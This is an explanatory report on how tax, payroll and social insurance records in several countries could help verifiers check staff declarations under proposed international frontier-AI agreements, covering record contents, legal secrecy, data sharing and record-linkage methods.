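# Tax and social security records as evidence of AI employment, and the precedents for sharing them across borders

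## Why a verifier would want wage records

In most countries an employer must tell the state whom it pays, how much and when. The tax authority uses these reports to collect income tax. Social insurance funds, which pay pensions, sick pay and unemployment benefit, use them to collect contributions and to work out what each worker can later claim. A wage record is one entry in these reports, linking a person, an employer, a period and an amount of pay. Where most people work in regular jobs, few other records cover as much of the workforce.

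Some proposed international agreements would limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Such an agreement could require each state to submit a personnel declaration, a list of the people who work on a defined kind of AI development. A verifier (an international body or the officials of another state) would then have to find out whether anyone is missing from the list, and wage records could help. No AI treaty today requires such a list or gives a verifier access to tax or social insurance files.

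The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, checks separately whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts its own framework from this distinction. An inspector can test whether a staff list is correct by meeting the people on it, but it is much harder to test whether names are missing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state can give a credible account of what a known team does but can hardly show that no other team exists. According to the same paper, verifiers in practice start from declarations and look for omissions in parallel.

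A wage file could help with that second task. If a laboratory declares 1,200 people and its payroll filings list 3,000, the verifier can ask about the other 1,800. The verifier can also trace people to their employers, and could ask about a researcher who left a declared laboratory last year and now draws a salary from an unfamiliar company.

The length of the list would depend almost entirely on how the agreement defines the work it covers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) counted 2,708 contributors credited in six developers' own publications, then raised the figure to about 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish no comparable numbers. They think the group that really matters is smaller, probably in the hundreds. They also put attendance at the top AI conferences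 at about 70,000, and the number of people with basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions or tens of millions.

Published credits are an unreliable guide to how many people a developer should declare. Baker and colleagues counted 712 "core contributors" and 1,254 total contributors in Google DeepMind's credits for its Gemini models, and either could be the right number to declare. OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 name 287 people but apparently leave out the Microsoft staff who helped with the infrastructure. Counts of the same paper can also differ. Baker and colleagues, who excluded external collaborators, counted 529 names in Meta's Llama 3 paper, while Scher and colleagues counted 559.

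### People in the published proposals

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on chips and data centres, which are large, costly and hard to hide. Research is easier to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end H100 chips for around half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The people able to advance frontier AI number perhaps in the tens of thousands, which makes them a natural focus for monitoring.

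*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the proposal that comes closest to using wage records. The treaty would ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Article IX would have a central Research Controls division develop ways to verify the ban. Its examples are interviews, auditors stationed inside high-risk organisations, and monitoring the "employment status and whereabouts" of researchers who used to work on the restricted topics or now work in adjacent areas.

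A later version of the draft, by Scher and colleagues, keeps "employment status" but drops "whereabouts". The shorter clause is probably easier for a government to accept, because pay records reveal less than records of a person's travel. Harack and colleagues note that states may see a security risk in revealing where sensitive equipment is, and that revealing the detailed activities of key personnel raises a similar problem.

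A wage record is very nearly a record of employment status, yet neither version of Article IX mentions tax, payroll or social insurance files, or explains how the division would learn who employs whom. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work, but this precedent does not explain it either. The centre funded the researchers' projects, so it had its own reasons to know who was working on them, whereas an AI treaty body would have to learn about jobs that somebody else pays for.

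Baker and colleagues give people a larger role. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on devices in or around AI chips, and three rely on personnel: whistleblower programmes, interviews, and the work of national intelligence agencies. The personnel layers depend on it being hard to get hundreds of people to keep a secret. For the whistleblower layer, the inspected state would regularly send relevant employees to a building secured by the verifier, where they could talk without being overheard.

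Under this arrangement the state chooses whom to send, so it could leave people out. Baker and colleagues address this problem in a footnote. They suggest that the verifier could look at publications and social media, test whether a person has the knowledge that the claimed job requires, and compare the number of staff with what is usual for the role. Members of the group could also report the deception if the group is incomplete or contains impostors. The knowledge test detects impostors but not missing people. Publications and social media help only with people who have left a public trail, and a graduate hired straight into a secret project may not have left one. Wage records do not depend on a public trail, so they would be a sensible addition to the footnote's list.

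Baker and colleagues do not include wage records on their list or among their personnel layers. The closest mechanism is the financial audit, which they place among their supplementary mechanisms, those that are narrow or that a determined state could clearly get around. An auditor would check whether an organisation's cash flows add up. They concede that documents could be forged, though forgery is harder when insiders can report it. Wage records would probably belong in the same class.

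*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes "financial intelligence" among its ten methods, but the method covers only spending on equipment, not salaries. Governments would have banks flag large or unusual purchases of specialised AI hardware, monitor payments to chip makers, and compare the results with customs data. The proposal is modelled on the American system of suspicious activity reports. In the early 2010s, one bank's report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and to the seizure of more than $100 million.

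Wasil and colleagues list shell companies as the way to evade the method, but these might hide employment less well than chip purchases. A shell company can conceal who is really buying hardware, but if it employs engineers and files its payroll reports, each engineer's name still appears in the state's files, under an unfamiliar employer.

Two catalogues of verification methods come close to proposing wage records as evidence, but neither does. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) include an entry called "Tracking of relevant personnel", which puts the number of relevant experts at hundreds to thousands. It proposes "various measures" to confirm that they are not helping a covert project, but names none. A separate entry on financial intelligence covers raw materials, chips and other data centre components. Scher, writing two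 years later, expects that high-risk organisations and individuals would have to declare themselves, and suggests that intelligence agencies might use financial data to detect chip rentals "or hiring". That mention of hiring is the closest either catalogue comes to payroll evidence, and none of Scher's 28 mechanisms uses tax, payroll or social insurance files.

A lack of ideas does not explain the omission. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of eight detailed proposals, found up to a hundred policies in a single source. Perhaps the authors, who mostly come from computing and arms control, did not think of using tax records, or thought of it and expected legal obstacles.

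There are also reasons to doubt the whole approach. Harack and colleagues call the monitoring of relevant people "likely infeasible". Wage records make it a little more feasible, since the state already collects them and nobody has to be followed, but an undeclared team is as hard to rule out as before if its employer files nothing. Frontier companies are also automating the work of their own researchers, and Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement enters into force. Their work would not appear in wage records because they draw no salary. Baker and colleagues answer that some people would remain, such as managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres. That is plausible, but a verifier would then need to look for electricians as much as for researchers.

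### One month's pay

An engineer in a hypothetical country earns a gross salary of 10,000 a month and owes 2,500 in income tax and 1,000 in social insurance contributions. The employer owes another 1,000 in contributions on top of the salary.

On payday the employer deducts the tax and the engineer's contribution and transfers the remaining 6,500 to the engineer's bank account. This deduction is called withholding, and the employer must report it. The employer sends the 2,500 in tax to the tax office with a return. In some countries every return names each employee. In others the return gives only a total for the workforce, and the employer files a statement for each named employee after the end of the year. The employer also sends 2,000 in contributions to the social insurance fund, with a report that lets the fund credit the month to the engineer's account. In some states the tax office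 collects both sums and passes the fund its share. After the year ends, the engineer receives a statement of pay and tax and can use it to claim credit for the tax withheld. By then the employer, the engineer and the authorities all hold figures that ought to agree.

One reason for an employer to report wages honestly is that they are a deductible business cost. The engineer costs the company 11,000 a month. If profits are taxed at 25 per cent, reporting that cost cuts the company's tax bill by 2,750, so the net cost is 8,250. Paying the engineer 6,500 in secret would save 4,500 in tax and contributions but lose the 2,750 tax saving, leaving the company 1,750 better off. The deduction therefore removes more than half of the gain from cheating, but some incentive to cheat remains.

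Part of the pressure on employers to report wages has to come from penalties and from the engineers themselves. An engineer whose job is off the books loses pension rights and unemployment cover, and may need proof of income for a mortgage or a residence permit. In a company with hundreds of staff, any one of them can complain. Large private employers therefore have good reason to report the wages they pay, whatever the work is.

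The reasoning is weaker for a government laboratory, which usually pays no tax on profits and may have a secret budget. A state that keeps the records could also alter them.

Even an honest wage record shows what a person does at work only incidentally, for example where an accident insurance premium depends on the type of job. States built these files to collect money, and the tax on 10,000 is the same whether an engineer trains language models or repairs air conditioning. A wage record can show that a laboratory paid someone in March, but a verifier needs other evidence to learn whether that person belongs on a list of frontier AI staff.

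### Secrecy and the routes between tax offices

The verifier would first have to see the file. Tax officials work under tax secrecy, a legal duty not to disclose what they hold about a taxpayer. The usual justification is that people and companies report more fully when they trust the tax office to keep their information confidential. Exceptions to the duty vary from country to country. The verifier would need a legal gateway, which is a provision permitting a disclosure that secrecy would otherwise forbid.

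The wage record may also be held outside the company's home country. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. A verifier who could read only the company's home filings might never learn of that employee. Tax authorities have long had a similar problem with income earned abroad, which they solve by treaty. Each state designates a competent authority, often an office in the finance ministry or tax administration, that may send and receive information under the treaty.

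Exchange on request is one of the two main ways competent authorities share information. One authority asks another about an identified person or group, and has to show that the answer could plausibly matter to its own taxes. This would suit a verifier who wants to know who now pays a particular researcher. It suits the search for missing staff less well because the verifier does not have their names, although a request about everyone on one company's payroll might get around that.

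In automatic exchange, tax authorities send each other agreed categories of data in bulk at fixed intervals, without a request. This is closer to what a verifier needs to test completeness, provided that wages are among the agreed categories. Exchange on request and automatic exchange both exist to help states collect tax, and using the information for anything else generally requires further permission. An AI verifier is not a competent authority under any tax treaty, so it currently could not request the data or receive it in bulk.

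## What payroll and social insurance filings record

How much a verifier could learn from a wage file depends on what a government asks employers to report. This section starts with the United States because several leading frontier AI companies are based there and its employers report information in several filings that many countries collect in one.

Suppose a laboratory in California hires an engineer who starts work on 2 March 2026. The authorities first learn the engineer's name from a new-hire report, which every employer must file within 20 days. Congress required these reports in 1996 to help states find parents who owe child support. According to the Administration for Children and Families' *New Hire Reporting* (2022), federal law requires seven items: the employee's name, address and Social Security number, the employer's name, address and federal identification number, and the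 date of hire, meaning the employee's first day of paid work.

The report goes to a state directory and then to a national file. The Office of Child Support Enforcement's *A Guide to the National Directory of New Hires* (2020) gives the state five business days to process a report and three more to send it on, and gives the national office two to post it. The engineer's record should therefore be in the national file by early April. Only agencies that Congress has named can use the file, and only for purposes Congress has set.

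A new-hire report shows neither pay nor job title, and the federal scheme requires no matching report when the engineer leaves. The penalties are also small, since federal law caps a state's fine at $25 for each missing employee, or $500 if the employer and employee conspired. A laboratory that conspired to leave out 1,800 people would owe at most $900,000 under this rule, perhaps less than it pays one senior researcher in a year.

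The second filing is the quarterly wage report, which state agencies use to run unemployment insurance. *Modernizing Employment Data Act*, an advocacy paper from the America First Policy Institute, puts its coverage at about 98.5 per cent of civilian wage and salary employment. The California laboratory must report its first-quarter wages by 30 April. The state then has until the end of July to send them to the national file, so the engineer's first wages may take almost five months to appear there.

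The laboratory must also file Form 941, a quarterly return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. It gives the total wages and tax for the quarter and the number of employees, but not their names. The count covers only the pay period that includes the 12th of March, June, September or December, so someone who works only in April and May is not counted. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 941* also tell employers to leave out active members of the armed forces, so a military laboratory's headcount could be too low even if no one has broken a rule.

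The last filing is Form W-2, an annual statement for each employee. The Social Security Administration's *EFW2 Tax Year 2026* (2026) sets 1 February 2027 as the deadline for the 2026 forms. The engineer's W-2 may therefore arrive eleven months after the first day of work, and a colleague hired at the start of January may have a W-2 that arrives after thirteen months. The IRS form shows the person's Social Security number and home address, the employer's number and address, and the year's pay and tax, but no start or end date. Since 2026 it has had a box for an occupation code, but only for people who receive tips, because a new deduction depends on their occupation. The form therefore does not show whether someone is a machine learning researcher.

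The W-2 has separate boxes for several measures of pay. In 2026, Social Security tax applies only to the first $184,500 of wages, while Medicare tax applies to all wages. A researcher who earns $1 million therefore has $184,500 in the box for Social Security wages and about $1 million in the box for Medicare wages. Very high pay is one of the few signs in these files that someone might be a sought-after AI researcher, and a verifier who looked only at the Social Security box would miss it.

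The IRS compares the totals on an employer's four quarterly Forms 941 with the W-2 totals for the year and may contact the employer if they disagree. It would probably contact an employer who left 50 people off the W-2s but included their wages on the Forms 941. If the employer left them out of both, the totals would still agree.

### One line from a wage report

California EDD's *Electronic Filing Guide for the Quarterly Wage and Withholding Program* (2024), from the state's Employment Development Department, includes sample records for employers to follow. One of them is:

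`001234567,Jane,,Martinez,22321.00,22321.00,5684.00,S`

The first four fields are the Social Security number, first name, middle initial (blank here) and last name. The next three are the quarter's total wages, the part subject to state income tax, and the state income tax withheld. The final letter is a code for the insurance arrangements that cover the job. In the state's XML format, the employer's name, address and account number appear once, at the top of the file, with the quarter. The number of employees in each of the three months comes after the individual records.

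If this were a real record, it would be good evidence that the employer reported paying $22,321 to someone with that name and number during the quarter. It would not show how long Jane Martinez worked. She could have worked the whole quarter at about $89,000 a year, or started in the third month at about $268,000. The first salary would be low for an engineer at a frontier laboratory, and the second would be quite ordinary. The new-hire report would show which is right, since it has the date of hire, so the two files are much more useful when combined.

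The line has no job title. Nor does it show where she works, since the only address in the file is the employer's.

Routine computer checks can easily catch totals that do not match the employee records. In California EDD's sample XML file, for example, the only employee has $4,000 of taxable wages and $1,000 of tax withheld, but the company totals swap the two figures. These checks cannot detect a missing employee from the file if the employer has also left her out of the totals.

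### Occupation codes

Federal law requires very little of a state wage record. *The case for enhanced wage records* (Evermore and Raderman, 2026) explains that Congress asked only for each employee's name, Social Security number and wages, and that most states do not request occupation, work location or hours. The paper draws on interviews with officials in states thought to collect more than the minimum. California's format has no field for occupation, work location or hours. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in California, so the state file that matters most to a verifier is one of the less informative ones.

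Washington State, home to Microsoft and Amazon, requires more detail. Since the first quarter of 2024, employers there have had to report an occupation code or job title for every employee, along with hours worked. Under the Washington Employment Security Department's *About SOC codes*, employers report the duty that needs the most skill or education if an employee has several, and the most recent job if the employee changes jobs during the quarter. A researcher who spent the first ten weeks of a quarter on a frontier model and then became a product manager would appear for that quarter only as a product manager.

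The codes come from the federal Standard Occupational Classification, which has entries for software developers, data scientists, and computer and information research scientists, but none specific to AI. A free-text job title might be more useful, since a specialist would understand "pretraining researcher", but the employer chooses the title.

Some employers also fill in these fields carelessly. State officials told Evermore and Raderman about businesses that give every employee the same code, such as a hospital that lists its nurses and cleaners as doctors. Others report everyone as working at headquarters. Neither mistake changes what an employer owes in Washington, where the code has no effect on tax rates, so employers there have little reason to correct them. A laboratory that classed all its staff as software developers might have just filled in the form in a hurry.

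Industry codes, which classify the employer, do not solve the problem. *New Approaches to Characterize Industries* (Orrell, 2025) points out that AI is neither a well-defined scientific field nor a distinct industry. A language model company and a firm that writes accounting software can easily share a code, and a bank that employs AI researchers may still have a bank's code.

Germany and France have had occupation codes in their national systems for much longer. A German employer notifies the social insurance system once a year and whenever someone joins or leaves. Each notification includes a nine-digit activity key. The first five digits give the occupation, and the fifth grades how demanding the job is. The other four cover schooling, vocational training, whether the person works through a temporary employment agency, and the type of contract. Employers report pay only up to the ceiling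 for pension contributions, so the figure understates a top researcher's salary, as the American Social Security figure does.

A French employer files a single monthly declaration, the *déclaration sociale nominative*, which covers both social insurance and the income tax withheld from pay. It includes an occupation code, a job title and the dates of the contract. The French classification has a category for engineers in computing research and development, which is closer than most to what a verifier needs. It would cover a researcher at Mistral, the Paris AI company, but also a developer of banking software. In a company with 3,000 employees, a verifier could still use the code to shorten a search, and might rule out the cooks and lawyers and ask about the engineers.

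### Faster files, and China

The United Kingdom collects wage data more quickly than any of these systems. British employers must send a Full Payment Submission to the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), each time they pay staff (HMRC, *PAYE5025*). They usually do this on or before payday, according to *Reporting PAYE real time*, guidance from the British tax charity LITRG. A verifier with access to these submissions could therefore see a new employee within weeks of their starting work, or 40 people leaving a declared laboratory in the same month.

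The submission identifies employees by their National Insurance number, and HMRC forbids employers to make one up or use somebody else's (*RTI Data Item Guide 2024 2025*). It also has a field for the date an employee leaves, but a leaving date does not always mean a new job, because employers also use this field to record a death. The submission has no occupation code. In 2025-26 HMRC added a field for the postcode of the employee's workplace (*RTI schema changes 2024-25 to 2025-26*). This field is mainly for a tax relief for employers in freeports and other special zones, so it will probably be blank for most AI staff.

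In China, an employer withholds income tax from wages and sends the tax authority a return listing each employee's identity number and pay, normally by the 15th of the following month. The employer also submits a separate form with each employee's details, including the dates of joining and leaving. It must register a new employee for social insurance within 30 days. The pay figure in the insurance file is less reliable, because contributions stop rising once pay reaches about three times the local average wage and some employers understate pay to save money. The tax return would therefore be the better source for salaries, but the insurance file would be a useful check on who works for whom.

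| | US new-hire report | California wage report | US Form W-2 | UK Full Payment Submission | German notification | French monthly declaration | Chinese withholding return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person identifier** | Social Security number | Social Security number | Social Security number | National Insurance number | Pension insurance number | Social security number | Taxpayer number, usually the identity card number |
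| **Employer identifier** | Federal employer number | State account number | Federal employer number | Payroll tax reference | Establishment number | Company and establishment numbers | Unified social credit code |
| **Pay** | None | Quarterly total | Annual total | Each payment | Total for the period, up to a ceiling | Monthly | Monthly |
| **Start and end dates** | Start only | Neither | Neither | Both | Both | Both | Both, in a separate form |
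| **Occupation** | None | None | Tipped work only | None | Code | Code and job title | No standard code |
| **Workplace** | Employer's address, sometimes the worksite | Employer's address | Employer's address | Postcode field, often blank | From the establishment number | From the establishment number | Employer's registered location |
| **Frequency** | Once per hire | Quarterly | Yearly | Every payday | On joining and leaving, and yearly | Monthly | Monthly |
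| **Delay** | 20 days | One month after the quarter | One month after the year | None, or very little | Up to six weeks after joining | 5th or 15th of the next month | 15th of the next month |
| **Agency with the file** | State and national new-hire directories | Employment Development Department | Social Security Administration and IRS | HMRC | Health and pension insurers, Federal Employment Agency | Social insurance bodies and tax authority | Tax authority |

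The French declaration would probably suit a verifier best, because it is monthly and records employment dates, job title and establishment. The American files have wide coverage, but a verifier would have to combine at least two of them to learn when a person started and how much they earn. Researchers who study the American labour market have the same difficulty. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) describes a Census Bureau programme that links workers to their employers over time by Social Security number. The programme's data arrive four to six months late and include the employer's industry but not the worker's occupation.

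### People who are lawfully missing

A missing wage record does not show that anyone has broken the law. Contractors are the largest group who may lawfully lack one. Wage reports cover employees, and an engineer who invoices a laboratory for six months of work is usually not an employee. Federal law does not require new-hire reports for contractors either, although some states do. In the United States the client normally reports payments to contractors to the IRS on a 1099-series form instead. Beech notes that these data can take a year or more to become available to researchers. An access clause that covered "wage records" but not payments to contractors would leave out people who may work alongside the laboratory's employees.

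Some companies have their payroll run by a professional employer organisation. If the IRS has certified the organisation, the law generally treats it as the employer for the wages it pays. It files one combined Form 941 for all its clients and must attach a schedule that divides the amounts among them. An uncertified organisation has to attach the schedule only if a client claims a payroll tax credit for research, which is worth up to $500,000 a year to a small business. A young AI company might well claim that credit, but if it did not, its payroll might appear only as part of the total for all the organisation's clients.

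Large companies can cause the same confusion. Microsoft presumably paid its staff who helped with the infrastructure for GPT-4, so they would not have appeared on OpenAI's payroll. A parent company may also employ everybody and lend them to a subsidiary with hardly any staff of its own. A verifier would need a chart of the corporate group to interpret the employee counts.

Founders can be missing too. Washington State does not require wage reports for some corporate officers, and in a company of ten people the officers may be the best researchers. New arrivals sometimes appear late, because an American employer cannot file a new-hire report without a Social Security number. If a foreign researcher on a visa does not yet have one, the 20-day filing period begins when the number arrives.

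Doctoral students are harder to classify, and AI research depends on them. Lane's *The Role of WLMI and Research Entities* gives a preliminary count of 46,385 people paid from AI-related grants of the US National Science Foundation at a group of universities, 65 per cent of them students or trainees. Lane's project planned to search Ohio's wage records for people trained in AI. A student employed as a research assistant usually receives a W-2, but student jobs at the student's own university are generally outside unemployment insurance, so the state wage file may not include them. A student who lives on a fellowship may have no wage record, because the university does not pay the stipend as wages. British research council stipends are free of income tax and do not go through payroll.

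Government staff can be missing from these filings for security reasons. The American law on new-hire reports exempts employees of intelligence agencies if the head of the agency decides that a report could endanger the employee or compromise a mission. The other parties to an AI agreement would worry most about a secret state project, and this exemption could legally keep its staff out of the reports.

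A company's employees abroad appear in another country's files, if in any. A Californian company with an office in London normally reports its British staff to HMRC, perhaps under the name of a subsidiary. If it hires one engineer in a country where it has no office, it may use a local firm as the legal employer. The engineer then appears on that firm's payroll, among people who work for hundreds of unrelated clients.

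Some countries do not tax wages, so they have no withholding returns. The United Arab Emirates is the most important of them for AI, because Abu Dhabi has large computing projects and develops its own models. Its Wages Protection System, which began in 2009, provides another kind of wage record. Private employers pay salaries through banks or other approved agents, and each payment comes with a file that identifies the worker, the pay period and the amount. The labour ministry compares these payments with the workers registered to each company to find employers who pay late or not at all.

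This could be nearly as useful to a verifier as a tax file, and it also shows that wages were paid, which a tax return alone does not prove. However, the system serves employers registered with the ministry, while government employees and some of the country's free zones have their own arrangements, so a state research institute could easily be outside it. By contrast, employers in an American state without an income tax, such as Texas, still file federal tax forms and unemployment insurance wage reports.

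### Headcounts that anyone can read

A verifier can get some of this information without a treaty, because several countries publish figures from payroll or insurance records, usually without names.

British companies must state their average number of employees in their annual accounts unless an exemption applies, and larger ones must also report their staff costs. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had about 400 employees in 2016 and staff costs equivalent to about $138 million, or $345,000 per employee. The average cost per employee is better evidence of the kind of people on the payroll than the headcount is. But accounts can appear nine months or more after the financial year ends, and a team formed late in the year is not visible in an annual average.

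Private American companies have no such duty, so outsiders have to rely on other filings. Charities file public tax returns. OpenAI's return for 2016, when it was still purely a non-profit, reported 52 employees and more than $1.9 million in pay for Ilya Sutskever, its research director. After OpenAI moved its research into a commercial company, its public returns no longer provided this information. Employers with a retirement plan usually file a Form 5500 every year. The Labor Department publishes these forms, which give the number of active participants. If almost everyone at a company joins the plan, this number is close to the headcount. It may leave out recent hires who do not yet qualify, and several companies in a group may share one plan.

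Visa data are more detailed. The Labor Department publishes information from employers' applications under temporary visa programmes, including the H-1B for skilled workers. According to Beech, the data include job titles, occupation codes, wages and worksite locations, while California's wage file has only the wages. But the visa data describe posts that employers wanted to fill, not the people who filled them, and they leave out American citizens. Job advertisements have a similar limit. Beech cites a 2024 analysis in which 18 to 22 per cent of online listings were for jobs the company never meant to fill.

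In China, companies file annual reports with the market regulator, which publishes them online. The reports give the number of employees insured under each branch of social insurance, and Chinese journalists and investors often use this number to judge whether a company is as large as its owners claim. A verifier could compare it with the number of people credited in an AI company's papers. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, for example, credits about 200 people. DeepSeek has companies in Hangzhou and Beijing, and it grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund with its own staff, so a verifier would have to add up the insured employees of all these companies before making the comparison. The total could still be too low, since Chinese employers often pay an agency to insure staff who live in other cities, and those people then count as the agency's employees.

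## Checking a declared staff list against the records

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked academic papers to American wage records and followed 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. They studied why universities were losing AI staff to companies, and they used anonymous identifiers instead of names. A verifier would have a different purpose but would also need to find particular researchers among millions of workers.

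The wage data came from Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics, the Census Bureau programme that Beech describes. It combines the states' quarterly wage reports and covers over 95 per cent of private employment. The papers came from Microsoft Academic Graph, a public database of academic publications. Akcigit and colleagues counted someone as an AI researcher if the field they had published in most was one of seven. These include machine learning and computer vision, but also data science and mathematical optimisation, so the 42,000 probably include many people who have never worked on a large AI model.

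### Finding a researcher in the wage file

Wage reports identify people by Social Security number, but a paper gives only an author's name and institution, so Akcigit and colleagues matched authors to wage reports in three stages.

A Census Bureau matching system first searched for everyone with the author's name who lived within 50 miles of the institution, which could return many candidates for a common name. The researchers then looked for the institution in the bureau's register of businesses, using its federal employer number if that was public and its name and location if not. Finally, they compared both results with the wage data and kept a candidate only if the institution had employed that person within two years of the paper's publication.

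Suppose a paper lists Wei Chen, of a university in Pittsburgh, as an author. The search might find 30 people called Wei Chen in the area. If the university paid only one of them around the time of the paper, that person is almost certainly the author.

This method matched 63 per cent of author-paper pairs, and at least one author for 81 per cent of papers. The appendix gives two main reasons for the failures. First, some authors live more than 50 miles from the institution listed on the paper. Although 97 per cent of American workers commute less than that, academics often list an honorary post, sometimes in another country. Second, the database has only an initial for the first name or surname of 16 per cent of authors. Doctoral students without a wage record also go unmatched.

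A match rate of 63 per cent would be far too low for checking a declaration. If a laboratory declared 1,200 people by name and institution alone, the verifier might fail to find about 440 of them, even if they were all genuine.

Better information about each person helps a great deal. Akcigit and Goldschlag (2025) used the same basic method in an earlier study, *Measuring the Characteristics and Employment Dynamics of U.S. Inventors*, and matched 93 per cent of 4.9 million inventor records from American patents. A patent gives the inventor's own city and state, so they could start the search near where the inventor lived. They also accepted some matches without a wage record, where a name was rare enough to identify one person. Patents with a matched inventor received an average of 6.6 citations in their first five years, compared with 3.6 for the others, so the people they missed were not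 a random sample.

A match can also pick the wrong person. *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System* (Layne, Wagner and Rothhaas, 2014) measured how often the Census Bureau's system did this. The researchers took records whose Social Security numbers the bureau had verified, removed the numbers, and let the system find the same people again. With names, birth dates and addresses from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, it found 52.4 million of 53.1 million people and misidentified only 0.005 per cent of those it found. Commercial data gave much worse results. Searches by name and birth date, without addresses, were wrong for 4 to 7 per cent of the people they found, partly because many birth dates were incomplete.

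A personnel declaration should give each person's full name, date of birth and home address, and preferably a tax or social insurance number. Governments may be reluctant to hand over such a list because a foreign intelligence service would also find it useful, but there are ways to compare two lists without disclosing either.

### Researchers who stop publishing

Publications are a poor way to keep track of researchers who join companies. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry with academics who moved to another university. Three years after the move, those in industry published about 65 per cent fewer papers a year than expected from this comparison, and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything. In 2019, 68 per cent of the AI researchers in the study worked in industry, but industry produced only about a third of the papers.

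These researchers still appeared in the wage data every quarter. Their patents increased more than sixfold, but patent applications normally stay confidential for 18 months, and a secret project would not file any. Wage records are therefore most useful for tracking the people a verifier is most likely to lose track of.

However, the study included only researchers who had published a paper. University grant payrolls can help to find the others. In *Building better intelligence about investments in artificial intelligence*, Lane, Owen Smith and Weinberg started with 3,143 lead researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, and used their grants to find the roughly 46,000 grant-funded people in Lane's count. Each lead researcher's grants led to about 15 other people, many of whom may never publish a paper.

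A verifier could combine these payrolls with publications, conference programmes and the credits for published models to make a list of known researchers. The list would be long, and most people on it would have nothing to do with frontier AI.

### Four questions for the wage file

With a declaration, a list of known researchers and access to wage records, a verifier could check whether each declared person is on the stated employer's payroll and identify anyone on that payroll whom the state has not declared. The verifier could also trace where known researchers went after leaving their jobs, and look for unusually high pay that might indicate an undeclared team.

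The check on declared people is the easiest. It is mainly useful for finding impostors, such as junior programmers whom a state presents for interview in place of its real researchers. The verifier would check dates and pay as well as names. A "lead researcher" who joined the payroll a week before the declaration, or who earns $60,000 a year at a company where others earn ten times as much, would need explaining. A missing record would be less suspicious, since there are many lawful reasons for one.

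Some people will be on two payrolls. Between 2017 and 2021, 11.5 per cent of academic AI researchers also had a job outside academia, according to Akcigit and colleagues. This is an undercount because it excludes consultancy work. A professor who spends one day a week at a frontier laboratory may well belong on the declaration, even if the university pays most of their salary.

To find undeclared people at a known employer, the verifier looks for names in the records that are missing from the declared list. The laboratory that declared 1,200 of its 3,000 staff could explain, by department, why it left out the other 1,800, and the verifier could then interview a random sample of them. If 40 of the 1,800 should have been declared, a sample of 100 would have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The verifier would still have to recognise that person as a researcher, and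 a company that expected the interviews would presumably prepare its staff for them.

This comparison works only for employers that the verifier knows about and can identify in the file. This is usually simple for large companies. For example, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, lists the company's federal employer number on the first page.

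Tracing people who leave can lead to employers the verifier does not know about. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reported that nearly 70 specialists had left Seed, the team that builds ByteDance's main AI models, over the past year. About 30 of them went to Tencent. A verifier with Chinese wage records could look up the other 40 or so, including those not prominent enough for a journalist to follow.

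There would be many moves to check. The Chinese commentator 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, cites figures from People in AI which suggest that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. A move to an unfamiliar employer would not be suspicious in itself. By the end of the period that Akcigit and colleagues studied, 3.8 per cent of academic AI researchers under 40 were leaving each year for large, long-established companies, and 2.6 per cent were leaving for companies that were fairly small, fairly young or both. The second group made up about two in five of those who left.

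Several researchers moving to the same obscure employer would be stronger evidence, particularly if they had worked on the same part of a model. People who disappear from the wage file are also worth checking, but they may have moved abroad, founded a company, retired or died. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*, reported that the company's stock market listing would make its average employee worth more than $40 million. After a listing like that, a verifier should expect some employees to retire young.

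### Pay as a signal

Of the four signals, only high pay can be used without a declaration or a list of names. A verifier could search a country's whole wage file for people paid as much as AI researchers and see who employs them.

The historical data offer some support for this idea. Akcigit and colleagues found that, in 2015 dollars, the earnings threshold for the top 1 per cent of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 a year in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while the university threshold rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. Researchers who moved to industry also gained 63 per cent in earnings compared with those who moved between universities. But most AI researchers earned far less than the top 1 per cent. Between 2011 and 2021, men in industry averaged $158,000 and women $113,000, similar to what many lawyers and dentists earn.

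Frontier companies now pay much more. PYMNTS's *AI Startups* reported base salaries from American visa filings made before Meta's 2025 recruitment drive. OpenAI paid 29 technical staff $200,000 to $530,000, and Anthropic paid 14 people $300,000 to $690,000. These figures exclude bonuses and shares. The average in Fore's *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (2026) includes people who do no research, since it covers about 4,000 staff, according to the technology site TechSpot. The Israeli newspaper Calcalist cites reports that Meta offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

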